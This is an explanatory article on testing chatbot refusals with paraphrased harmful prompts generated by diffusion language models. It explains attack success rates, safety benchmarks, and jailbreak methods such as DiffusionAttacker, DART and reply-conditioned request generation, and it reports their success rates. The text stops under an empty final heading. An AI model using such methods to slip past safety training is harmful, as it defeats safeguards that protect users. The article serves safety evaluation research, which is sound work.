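# Diffusion-generated paraphrases of harmful prompts, and whether paraphrase robustness is a fair test of AI safety

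## What a refusal test measures and where paraphrasing comes in

A refusal test measures how often a chatbot declines requests that its developer wants it to decline. Testers send the chatbot a list of such requests and report the share of replies that contained harmful material. Most lists word each request only one way. A paraphrase test uses many wordings of the same request, and a diffusion language model can generate thousands of them. Such a model writes by repeatedly refining a noisy or masked text and can change any part of it. Most chatbots are autoregressive, which means they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses a diffusion model to write prompts on which another model then trains. Researchers also test diffusion models themselves for safety, and *Diffusion LLMs as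 Targets and Adversaries* (2026) covers both roles, but in the paraphrase tests discussed here the diffusion model only writes the prompts.

Important decisions depend on the results of refusal tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that safety tests inform decisions such as whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests.

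### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, on example conversations and on ratings of its replies, until it answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The model learns this mechanism from examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Because every example has a particular wording, language and length, the model may have learned something about the wording as well as the harm.

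Outright refusal is no longer the only behaviour that developers train for. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes a method that focuses on whether the reply is safe, and opens with a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a holiday show or building explosives, and the wording of the question does not reveal which. A model can give a partial answer that helps someone planning a show but is of little use to someone building explosives. Counting refusals would miss this, so evaluators usually want to measure unsafe compliance, which means giving usable harmful content instead of refusing.

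A jailbreak is a prompt that draws out content the model was trained to withhold. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) treats jailbreaking as a search problem. Given a harmful goal *G*, an attacker looks for a prompt *P* such that a judge decides the model's reply to *P* fulfils *G*. The prompt can be any sequence of tokens, including a polite rewording, a translation, a role-play or gibberish, so paraphrases make up only a small part of the search space.

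### How a standard test runs

The test begins with seed requests, each the original wording of something that the tested model ought to refuse. The model under test is the target model. A judge, which may be a person or another model, labels every reply as harmful or not, and the attack success rate is the share that the judge labels harmful. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate for one harmful behaviour *y* as

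$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where the method *g* has written *N* prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the behaviour, $f_T(x_i)$ is the target model's reply to one of them, cut off after *T* tokens, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The cut-off sounds like a technicality, but with the simple string-matching judges of earlier work, the choice of *T* alone moved the rate by up to 30%. If the only prompt is the seed itself, then *N* is 1, each seed scores 0 or 1, and the headline percentage is the average over seeds.

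The name of this statistic is a little misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that it sounds like the fraction of attacks that succeed, whereas many studies report the fraction of goals that an attacker reached, however many tries each goal took. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states whether the denominator is seeds or attempts.

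Most of the seed prompts in this literature come from three public lists. The oldest, AdvBench, was introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and contains 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. Its makers worked from the usage policies of four AI companies and tried to exclude anything that many people might want for a benign reason. JailbreakBench, released in spring 2024, has 100 behaviours, with 18% taken from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Its makers, Chao and colleagues, compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts before choosing one. This check matters more as the number of replies grows.

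These lists are old for the field, but researchers still use them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) includes HarmBench among the five benchmarks in a standard suite for comparing models. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes all 370 of its seeds from HarmBench and AdvBench. Even companies with large private test sets run the public ones so that outsiders can compare results, according to *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026).

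The same position paper criticizes the contents of the public lists. They typically hold 100 to 500 prompts, mostly short, repetitive in structure, in English, and limited to a single turn. Some AdvBench items concern drugs that are illegal in only some countries, so a model that answers them may be doing what its developer intended. Chouldechova and colleagues found a worse case in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts by Chu and colleagues. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. In some other categories of that set, 80% to 94% of the prompts "succeeded" without any attack, which looks more like a fault in the list than in the models. A paraphrase test built on such a list has the same faults, because rewordings of an acceptable question are also acceptable.

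A refusal test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful seeds alone. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic to catch over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Two of the four attack methods that Chao and colleagues tried had a success rate of 0% on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, but the model also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index for current models that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, and gives the refusal rate more weight.

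### What a single wording assumes

Zhou and colleagues point out that testing each seed in only one wording assumes that this wording can represent the intent in general. They distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a score. A model may reply differently when it gets the same prompt twice, or when it gets the same request in other words. Repeating the seed reveals only the first kind of variation.

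Enlarging the list does not help with wording either. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Ten times as many prompts would narrow that interval considerably, but it would still apply only to new prompts of the same kind. If every prompt on the list is a short English instruction, the tester gets a precise estimate for short English instructions. Zhou and colleagues find that, in practice, testing a single wording underestimates unsafe compliance.

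A harmless example shows how wording can matter in a refusal test. Suppose a book club gives its members a chatbot with a standing instruction never to reveal the murderer in this month's novel. The seed request is "Who is the murderer?" A tester writes three paraphrases of it by hand, plus a fifth text that was meant to be a paraphrase but failed. The replies below are invented.

| Text sent to the assistant | Same request as the seed? | Reply | Correct label |
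|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the murderer in the novel? (the seed) | – | Refuses | Safe |
| Which character committed the murder? | Yes | Refuses | Safe |
| Please tell me the killer's name. | Yes | Refuses | Safe |
| So, whodunnit? | Yes | Names the murderer | Unsafe |
| Who is the murder victim in the novel? | No | Names the victim | Safe |

All five texts are variants in the loose sense that they came from an attempt to reword the seed (the seed itself is the trivial case), and together they form a small pool. Only the middle three are paraphrases. The question about the victim shares more words with the seed than they do, since it differs by a single noun phrase, but it asks for something the assistant is free to tell. It lacks what researchers call intent preservation.

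The attack success rate depends on how the tester scores the assistant, even when its behavior stays the same. A one-wording test uses only the top row, which gives a rate of 0%. Counting all four texts that ask for the murderer gives 25%. Including the victim question lowers the rate to 20%, because the assistant gets credit for keeping a secret that the question didn't ask for. A careless judge that looks for any character's name in the reply would also count the victim answer as a leak, raising the rate to 40%. A worst-of-N score, which counts the seed as broken if any variant succeeds, gives 100%.

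The careless judge's mistakes matter more under that last rule. Even if the assistant had also refused the "whodunnit" wording, the seed would still count as broken because of an innocent answer about the victim.

Tests also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Suppose the assistant had answered "whodunnit" by confidently naming the wrong character. HarmBench would count this as a success for the attacker, because Mazeika and colleagues include any reply that clearly tries to carry out the request, even if the content is incorrect. They do this to measure the model's safeguards separately from its competence. The judge that Zhou and colleagues used checks for useful content, so a wrong name would not count. Both criteria are defensible, but they can give different success rates for the same replies.

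The book club example differs from a real refusal test in two ways. The assistant receives the club's rule as an instruction, whereas refusals of dangerous requests come largely from training. The club's secret is also a single fact that a reply either contains or doesn't, while a reply to a real harmful request can give partial help, which is much harder for the judge to assess.

### Two questions and one meaning of "fair"

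A paraphrase test can measure how consistently a model treats equivalent requests, or it can search for a wording that gets past the model's refusal. Much of the disagreement over such tests seems to come from not saying which purpose is meant.

On the consistency question, the book-club assistant treated three of four equivalent requests the same way. That figure is meaningful only if the wordings all make the same request and resemble those the tester cares about, such as the ones club members would really use. Consistency also differs from safety. An assistant would be perfectly consistent if it named the murderer in response to all four wordings, or if it refused every question, including the one about the victim.

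The single leak is enough to answer the search question. Chouldechova and colleagues note that people often use red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as a kind of existence proof, which yields an example of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. For this purpose, the wordings need not be typical, and it matters little whether the prompt was a faithful paraphrase, provided the reply contains what the seed asked for. But a search that finds no leak shows only that this generator found none in this number of attempts. Since a jailbreak can be any text, a search confined to paraphrases leaves most possible prompts untested.

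Developers' own reports already separate ordinary from adversarial testing to some extent. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports the model's harmless response rate on single-turn requests, its over-refusal and its behaviour in longer conversations as separate results, which did not all move in the same direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has one section for challenging prompts and others for jailbreaks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds. In reports from November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates don't account for a persistent attacker making more than one attempt.

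A fair test, then, is one that is valid for a stated question. Chouldechova and colleagues define validity, a term from measurement theory, as the extent to which an instrument measures what it purports to measure. They ask testers to state beforehand what kind of reply counts as a success, which population of harmful goals the seeds represent, and under what conditions the attacker works. Testers who use paraphrases also have to state which wordings the test covers, and how many. A precise measurement can still be invalid. They note that one could define misbehaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it flawlessly without learning anything about safety.

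The same requirement applies to comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The comparison would be invalid however many patients took part. Comparing one model's score on the seeds alone with another model's worst-of-N score over a thousand variants has the same flaw.

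## How diffusion language models write and rewrite text

Diffusion models first became popular for generating images. Developers add noise to real data in small steps and train a neural network to remove it. The trained network can then generate a new image or sentence by starting from pure noise and removing it.

Diffusion is harder to apply to text than to images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. Continuous diffusion gets around this by turning words into numbers and adding noise to those, while masked diffusion hides whole words. Researchers also use these models to reword harmful requests. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists their advantages as varied samples, the use of context in both directions, and joint modelling of input and output.

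### Continuous diffusion

Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, built an early continuous model. It represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that the system learns during training. If $z_0$ stands for the embeddings of a whole sentence, the noisy version at step *t* is

$$z_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* grows. When $a_t$ is 0.25, the mixture contains 0.5 times the original numbers and about 0.87 times the noise. By the last step almost nothing of the sentence is left.

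The network *f* receives $z_t$ and the step number, and estimates the clean embeddings $z_0$. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert f(z_t,t)-z_0\rVert^2$. To write a sentence, the system starts from random numbers, uses the network to estimate the clean embeddings, adds back a little less noise than before, and repeats. Finally, it rounds each embedding to a word.

Li and colleagues had trouble with the rounding because the network's final output often did not correspond clearly to a single word. Making the network predict $z_0$ directly at every step helped, as did moving each guess to the nearest real word before adding the noise back, which they call clamping.

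Rewording also requires a source sentence. *DiffuSeq* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the model the source and target as one sequence but adds noise only to the target. After every step, the system resets the source to its original embeddings, so the network always works from an intact copy.

### Masked diffusion

Masked diffusion has since become the de facto standard, according to *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). A much-used example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. Its training loss is

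$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in H}-\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right]$$

$x_0$ is a training text of *L* tokens, and $x_0^i$ is its *i*-th token. For each text, training draws a hiding rate *t* uniformly between 0 and 1, then masks each token with probability *t* to produce the damaged copy $x_t$. *H* is the set of hidden positions. The sum covers only these positions, so training does not reward the network for copying visible tokens. $p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, gives to the correct token. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts, rates and masks.

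Suppose *t* is 0.25 and training hides two of eight tokens. If the network gives the correct words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss for this text is 4 × (0.69 + 1.39), or about 8.3. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that the factor 1/*t* compensates for the number of masks, because it gives each hidden token more weight when a text has few of them.

The weighting also has a theoretical justification: it makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, the usual measure of how improbable real text is under a model. In practice, it seems to matter less than one might expect. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares one-billion-parameter models trained with and without it. The unweighted loss converged faster, but the weighted loss gave better results at the end of training.

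Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, and turned it into a diffusion model with only about 0.6 trillion tokens. Dream outperformed LLaDA on most of the standard benchmarks they tried.

### A four-step example

Suppose a masked model has to reword the book-club question "Who is the murderer in the novel?" The question and the instruction to reword it stay visible throughout. Eight masks follow, shown below as squares, and the model fills them in four steps. For simplicity, each word is one token and there is no punctuation. Both runs are invented.

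| Share still masked | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 75% | □ □ □ □ murder □ □ novel | □ □ me □ □ □ killer □ |
| 50% | □ □ committed the murder □ □ novel | □ tell me □ □ novel's killer □ |
| 25% | Which □ committed the murder in □ novel | Please tell me □ the novel's killer □ |
| 0% | Which character committed the murder in the novel | Please tell me who the novel's killer is |

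At each step the network predicts all the masked words at once, but the system keeps only some of the predictions. When it goes from masking level *t* to a lower level *s*, it masks a share *s*/*t* of the new predictions again. In the first step that share is 75%, so it keeps two of the eight predictions and masks the other six. The next step predicts the six masked positions again, with the two kept words as added context. If the positions to keep are random, the number kept will vary around two.

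The early choices matter a lot. Once "me" and "killer" are in place, "Which character committed the murder" no longer fits.

Filling several positions in parallel can also cause errors, because the network predicts each position within a step independently of the others (*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, 2025). *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that could begin "They sell" or "She sells" but comes out as "She sell". Taking more steps, with fewer words in each, makes such errors less likely but requires more computation.

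A basic masked model can't repair such an error. It can fill the positions in any order, but it can't change a word it has kept. LLaDA's "remasking" only hides predictions made in the current step. Wang and colleagues designed a sampler that can also hide words from earlier steps and predict them again, and it works with models that are already trained. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny add-on network that selects which of LLaDA's tokens to reveal, keep or hide again. Their method scored higher on mathematics and code than the others they compared, within the small computing budgets they tested. So continuous models and masked models with this kind of sampler can change any part of their text, but not every masked model can.

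### Comparison with left-to-right models

An autoregressive model breaks the probability of a text into a product,

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p_\theta(x^i\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

in which each token depends only on the tokens before it. If someone fixes the last words of a sentence in advance, the model has no direct way to take them into account when it chooses the first word. It also can't go back and change a word it has already written.

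Despite this limitation, an ordinary chatbot rewords a question easily, because it reads the whole question before writing a new one from left to right. Developers have also found special training and decoding methods for filling gaps. On a test of filling gaps in computer code, Nie and colleagues measured 73.8 for LLaDA and 73.3 for Llama 3, an autoregressive model of the same size. A masked model needs no special method because it always works by filling gaps. Nie and colleagues point out that its loss is equivalent to training an autoregressive model on every possible order of the tokens, including left-to-right. Dream's users can choose an order close to left-to-right or a random one.

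### Request and reply as one text

The same property allows a masked model to work backwards from a reply to a request. Call the request *x* and the reply *y*. A joint model describes how probable each pair is, and one can split that probability in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

A chatbot uses $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a reply $y$ given a request $x$. An autoregressive model that processes requests before replies contains the reverse, $p(x\mid y)$, only implicitly. One could propose many requests and calculate how well each explains the reply, but the model doesn't generate a request directly from the reply. In reply-conditioned generation, a masked model takes both in a single sequence, with the reply visible and the request masked, and fills in the request.

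Given the invented reply "The gardener killed the colonel," a model that fills in the request might write "Who is the murderer?", "Who is the murder victim?" or "How does the novel end?", because the reply answers all three. Reply-conditioned generation produces requests that suit the reply, but some of them differ in meaning from the original request.

How well a diffusion model fills in a request from its reply depends on training. In LLaDA's first training stage, any token may be masked, so the model learns to predict earlier text from later text as well as the reverse. When Nie and colleagues then fine-tuned it on pairs of requests and replies, they masked only the replies, so this stage did not train it to fill in requests. Even in the first stage, a fully masked request next to a fully visible reply is rare. If each is eight tokens long, random masking produces this pattern about once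 in 219,000 draws, so the model has to generalise from other masking patterns.

Nie and colleagues tested backward generation with 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, a model had to produce the line before or after it.

| Line to produce | LLaDA 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 48.8 | 75.9 | 82.7 |
| Previous | 42.4 | 38.0 | 34.3 |

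LLaDA was nearly as good backwards as forwards, as the theory suggests. But it led only modestly in the backward direction and was far behind in the forward direction, so its even performance does not necessarily mean it is very good at either.

### Where the variety comes from

In a continuous model, each run starts from different random noise, so the same source sentence can produce different outputs. Gong and colleagues found that the diversity of DiffuSeq's outputs was determined very early in the process, regardless of how many steps followed.

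A masked model always starts from the same row of masks, so any randomness must come from later steps. The system can choose at random which positions to keep, and it can draw each word at random according to the network's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. One of LLaDA's published procedures does neither. It always takes the most probable word and masks the lowest-confidence predictions again, so the same prompt should give the same sentence every time.

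Giving up the randomness can improve accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the version of LLaDA without fine-tuning got 52.3% right when it hid predictions at random and 64.7% when it hid the least confident ones. For the fine-tuned version, the best confidence-based method, which works through the text in blocks, reached 73.8%, compared with 72.0% for random hiding. The effect of randomness on accuracy therefore varies a good deal, and these results may not carry over to paraphrasing.

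Any of these sources of variety can change the meaning of a prompt as well as its wording. Suppose a system masks one word of the seed, leaving "Who is the □ in the novel?", and fills it again. The words "killer", "victim" and "narrator" all fit, but only "killer" preserves the request. If the original question stays visible elsewhere in the prompt, a well-trained network should give "killer" the highest probability. Random draws will still sometimes pick a less probable word, and will do so more often as the randomness increases.

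### Paraphrasing everyday questions

Gong and colleagues tested DiffuSeq on a standard paraphrasing task, using a dataset of 147,000 pairs of questions with the same meaning from Quora, a question-and-answer website. The model had to paraphrase one question from a pair, and they compared its paraphrase with the other question.

They scored quality with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an output shares with the reference, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings and so gives some credit for synonyms. For diversity they generated three outputs per question and used two further measures. Div-4 is the share of four-word sequences in the set that are distinct. Self-BLEU applies BLEU to a set *S* of outputs, comparing each one with the rest:

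$$\text{self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{BLEU}\big(s,\,S\setminus\{s\}\big)$$

A low self-BLEU means that the outputs differ from one another.

| System | BLEU (higher is better) | BERTScore (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Div-4 (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuSeq | 0.241 | 0.837 | 0.273 | 0.864 |
| GPT-2 large, fine-tuned | 0.206 | 0.836 | 0.733 | 0.502 |
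| Transformer, trained for the task | 0.272 | 0.838 | 0.448 | 0.735 |

DiffuSeq was clearly the most varied of the three, and its quality looks similar to that of the two autoregressive systems. For the question "How do I make friends", Gong and colleagues print five GPT-2 outputs, four of them identical, and five different outputs from DiffuSeq, including "What is the best way to make friends?" but also "How can I make friends and more something?"

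However, the table's quality scores overstate the quality of DiffuSeq's typical output, because Gong and colleagues generated ten candidates per question and kept the one that agreed best with the others. Without this selection, or with only three candidates, DiffuSeq's BLEU score was lower than GPT-2's. The scores without selection are the relevant ones here, since a pool of variants contains every output and not just the best of ten.

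The diversity scores also need care, because *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (Buzzard, 2025) found very large differences between the versions of self-BLEU in use. DiffuSeq's released outputs scored 0.51 on Buzzard's version, compared with the 0.27 originally reported. Part of the gap may come from the number of outputs per question, since Buzzard normally compares five.

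Other results on diversity are mixed. *Text Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2022) reports that autoregressive outputs often began with the same words and that diffusion outputs varied more. However, *Meta-DiffuB* (2024) found that DiffuSeq and similar models often produced repetitive sentences on the hardest examples. Most of these comparisons use small models or GPT-2, so they don't show whether a current chatbot told to write ten different rewordings would produce less varied text than a diffusion model.

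Buzzard's experiments give the most direct evidence that more varied paraphrases can lose the source's meaning. Buzzard trained a small continuous model on the Quora questions and changed how strongly the source question steered the output. One source question came from someone who had lost access to a Gmail account and couldn't remember the password. With strong steering, the model repeatedly wrote "how do i reset gmail password?" With weak steering, the outputs varied more, but one was "how do i lose my writing password?" Clamping had a similar effect to strong steering, raising BLEU from 0.31 to 0.34 and self-BLEU from 0.60 to 0.82. A larger model would presumably write better English, but the trade-off between variety and closeness to the source would remain.

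A tester can't tell from the scores alone when a variant has moved too far from the seed. In the book-club example, the question about the victim would score higher than "So, whodunnit?" on word overlap with the seed. Self-BLEU and div-4 don't use the seed at all, so a set of unrelated questions would do very well on both.

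## How researchers have built pools of variants with diffusion models

A plain paraphraser such as DiffuSeq rewords a question without regard to how a chatbot will reply. Safety testers want wordings that draw out unsafe compliance, so they have to steer the generator. The published designs differ mainly in what they hold fixed during steering.

*DiffusionAttacker* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the seed request as a fixed input and steers its rewording. *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models* (Nöther, Singla and Radanović, 2025) introduces DART, a system that limits how far a new prompt may move from a reference prompt. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) fixes a harmful reply and uses an existing diffusion model to fill in a request that could have led to it.

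| | DiffusionAttacker | DART | Reply-conditioned generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The seed | A maximum distance from the reference prompt | The reply |
| Access to the target while building the generator or the prompts | Weights and internal activations | Replies only | None |
| Special training of the generator | On paraphrases, for each vocabulary | By trial and error, for each target | None |
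| Newest target | Claude 3.5, indirectly | Llama 2 | GPT-5 |

### Steering a rewrite of the seed

DiffusionAttacker builds on DiffuSeq. Wang and colleagues first trained the model on pairs of paraphrases and on Wikipedia text. While it turns noise into a sentence, their system repeatedly adjusts the draft with two goals in mind. One concerns the target model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while processing a prompt. A small classifier can tell harmful from harmless prompts by these numbers, and the system pushes the draft towards the harmless side. The other goal is to stay close to the seed, which the system does by reducing the penalty

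$$L_{\text{sim}}=1-\cos\big(e(x'),e(x)\big)$$

where *x* is the seed, *x'* is the draft and *e* is the average of a text's word embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the two averages point in the same direction, so the penalty is then zero.

This is a rather weak check on meaning. If each word's embedding is the same in every context, the average ignores word order, so "Did the gardener kill the colonel?" could become "Did the colonel kill the gardener?" without any penalty. The paraphrase training should make such swaps less likely, but the steering also pulls the draft away from what that training alone would produce.

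To steer the draft, the system has to calculate how small changes to it would alter the target's activations. This requires the target's weights, so the method works directly only on open models. The generator and the target also need the same token vocabulary, so a new target can require a newly trained generator.

Wang and colleagues tested DiffusionAttacker with 900 instructions from AdvBench and HarmBench. On Llama 3 8B, 87% of the rewritten prompts succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 54% for the best of five other methods. However, the preprint by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported only 74% for DiffusionAttacker on the same model and the same scores for the other methods, so its lead is 20 or 33 percentage points, depending on the version.

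The preprint also tests how much the diffusion model contributes. One measure it uses is perplexity, which describes how predictable a text is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log P(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\right)$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_N$ are the tokens of the prompt, and *P* is the probability the language model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/35, the perplexity would be 35. Perplexity is low for ordinary sentences and high for gibberish.

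On Llama 3, DiffusionAttacker's prompts had an average perplexity of about 35. When Wang and colleagues removed the diffusion model and adjusted random starting text directly, perplexity rose to about 299 and the success rate fell from 74% to 60%. Most of the success therefore seems to come from access to the target's internals, while the diffusion model mainly makes the prompts readable.

The method is also slow at building a large pool. Each prompt for Llama 3 took about 63 seconds on average, so 2,000 variants of one seed would take about 35 hours if the system generated them one at a time.

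For closed models, Wang and colleagues steered the rewrites with three open models at once and passed the results on to other attack methods. This raised those methods' success rates by 2 to 7 percentage points on GPT-4o, to a high of 49%, and by 5 to 9 points on Claude 3.5, to a high of 21%. These figures measure combinations of techniques, so they don't show how often rewording alone would have worked.

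### Limiting the distance from a reference prompt

Nöther and colleagues wanted to know whether a small change to a given prompt can make the reply harmful. They write the problem as

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[R\big(P,\,M(T_\theta(P))\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dist}\big(P,T_\theta(P)\big)\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } P$$

*P* is a reference prompt, $T_\theta(P)$ is its changed version, *M* gives the target's reply, *R* scores how harmful that reply is, and $\epsilon$ is the most change the tester allows. DART represents the whole prompt as a single embedding, adds a vector to it, and uses another model to turn the result back into text. It learns which vectors to add from the scores of the target's replies, so it needs no access to the target's weights.

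DART makes one change to the embedding rather than refining a noisy text over many steps, so it is not a diffusion model in the sense of the previous section, despite the paper's title. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe it as diffusion-style noising without a full sampler, and Nöther and colleagues themselves say only that text diffusion inspired the method. Its results are therefore weak evidence about what LLaDA or a similar model would produce.

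One of the two datasets of reference prompts consists of ordinary, harmless instructions, so those prompts are not seeds in the usual sense either. The other contains prompts that people wrote to provoke an AI assistant. The results below are for that second dataset, on two of the three targets. The success rate is the share of prompts that drew a toxic reply.

| Target | Limit $\epsilon$ | Success rate | Similarity to the reference prompt | Intent kept |
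|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Unchanged prompts | 1.6% | 1.00 | 100% |
| | 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.86 | 98% |
| | 0.5 | 3.9% | 0.74 | 82% |
| | 2 | 43.2% | 0.48 | 53% |
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged prompts | 0.2% | 1.00 | 100% |
| | 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.89 | 100% |
| | 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.73 | 84% |
| | 2 | 3.4% | 0.43 | 39% |

Human annotators supplied the last column by checking whether toxic replies still related to the reference prompt. On Vicuna, the success rate rose sharply only under the loosest limit, where nearly half of the toxic replies were no longer related. Counting only related replies, the rate still rose from about 3% at a limit of 0.5 to about 23% at a limit of 2, so lost intent doesn't explain the whole rise. But a reply can relate to the reference prompt even when the variant that produced it makes a different request.

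Nöther and colleagues conclude that autoregressive models do poorly at this task. An uncensored Llama 2 told to make small changes reached 1.7% on Vicuna, and a small autoregressive model that learned from Vicuna's replies reached 1.1%, both at a similarity of 0.69. DART did better while staying slightly closer to the reference prompts. However, the comparison includes only small, old rewriters, so it is weak evidence of what a current chatbot could do.

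The scores also measure toxic language, as detected by a classifier, rather than unsafe compliance more broadly. An insult could therefore count as a success, while calm, usable instructions for something dangerous might not. This could partly explain why, when Nöther and colleagues compared topics on Vicuna, DART succeeded more often on controversial and adult topics, where the replies included slurs, than on terrorism, self-harm or privacy. Most of the prompts DART found also contained typos, grammatical mistakes or unrelated words. Nöther and colleagues reasonably argue that safeguards should withstand such errors, but the test therefore measures robustness to errors as well as to rewording.

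### Starting from the reply

Earlier automatic methods mostly relied on autoregressive models that researchers had trained or prompted specifically to write attacks, as ML Safety Newsletter's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* explains. Lüdke and colleagues, whose first version appeared on October 31, 2025, use a diffusion model as its developers released it. They rely on the identity

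$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(y)}$$

where *x* is a request and *y* a reply. Because the reply stays the same, so does the denominator. The generator should therefore write each request about as often as that request accompanies the reply in its training data.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 exchanges about a novel contain the reply "The gardener killed the colonel." The request was "Who is the murderer?" in six of them, "How does the novel end?" in three and "Who is the murder victim?" in one. The murderer question and the reply have a joint probability of 0.006, and the reply has a probability of 0.010, so an ideal generator given that reply would produce the murderer question 60% of the time and different questions the other 40%.

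The generator doesn't receive the seed. Only the target reply, which JailbreakBench supplies for each harmful behaviour, connects the variants to the seed. DiffusionAttacker penalises moving away from the seed and DART limits how far variants can move, but this design does neither.

Lüdke and colleagues also explain why requests written by one model might work on another. They suppose that both models approximate a common reference distribution *q* of requests and replies, roughly the text on which developers train language models. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the largest gap between the generator and *q* in the probability of any set of requests, given the reply $y^*$. Let $\varepsilon_2$ be the corresponding gap between the target and *q* for replies. The chance $\alpha$ that one generated request scores at least $\tau$ for harmfulness on the target then satisfies

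$$\alpha\ \ge\ q\big(S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2}\mid y^*\big)-\varepsilon_1$$

where $S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2}$ is the set of requests whose replies under *q* have an average harmfulness score of at least $\tau+\varepsilon_2$.

Harmfulness scores lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of $\varepsilon_2$ in the probabilities of replies can change a request's average score by at most $\varepsilon_2$. If the gap is 0.1, a request that scores 0.6 under *q* scores at least 0.5 on the target. The generator might write such requests less often than *q* would, but their probability falls by at most $\varepsilon_1$. If they make up 5% of requests under *q* and $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.02, at least 3% of the variants should succeed, but the bound guarantees no successes if $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.05 or more.

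Safety training deliberately moves the target model away from ordinary text on harmful requests, which widens the second gap, $\varepsilon_2$. Lüdke and colleagues reply that *q* could be the safety-trained target itself. That removes the gap, but the argument then depends entirely on whether the generator writes requests that still work, which only an experiment can show. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that developers often filter harmful text out of training data, so the generator may model these exchanges poorly. The theory makes transfer between models plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the measurements.

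### The results on seven targets

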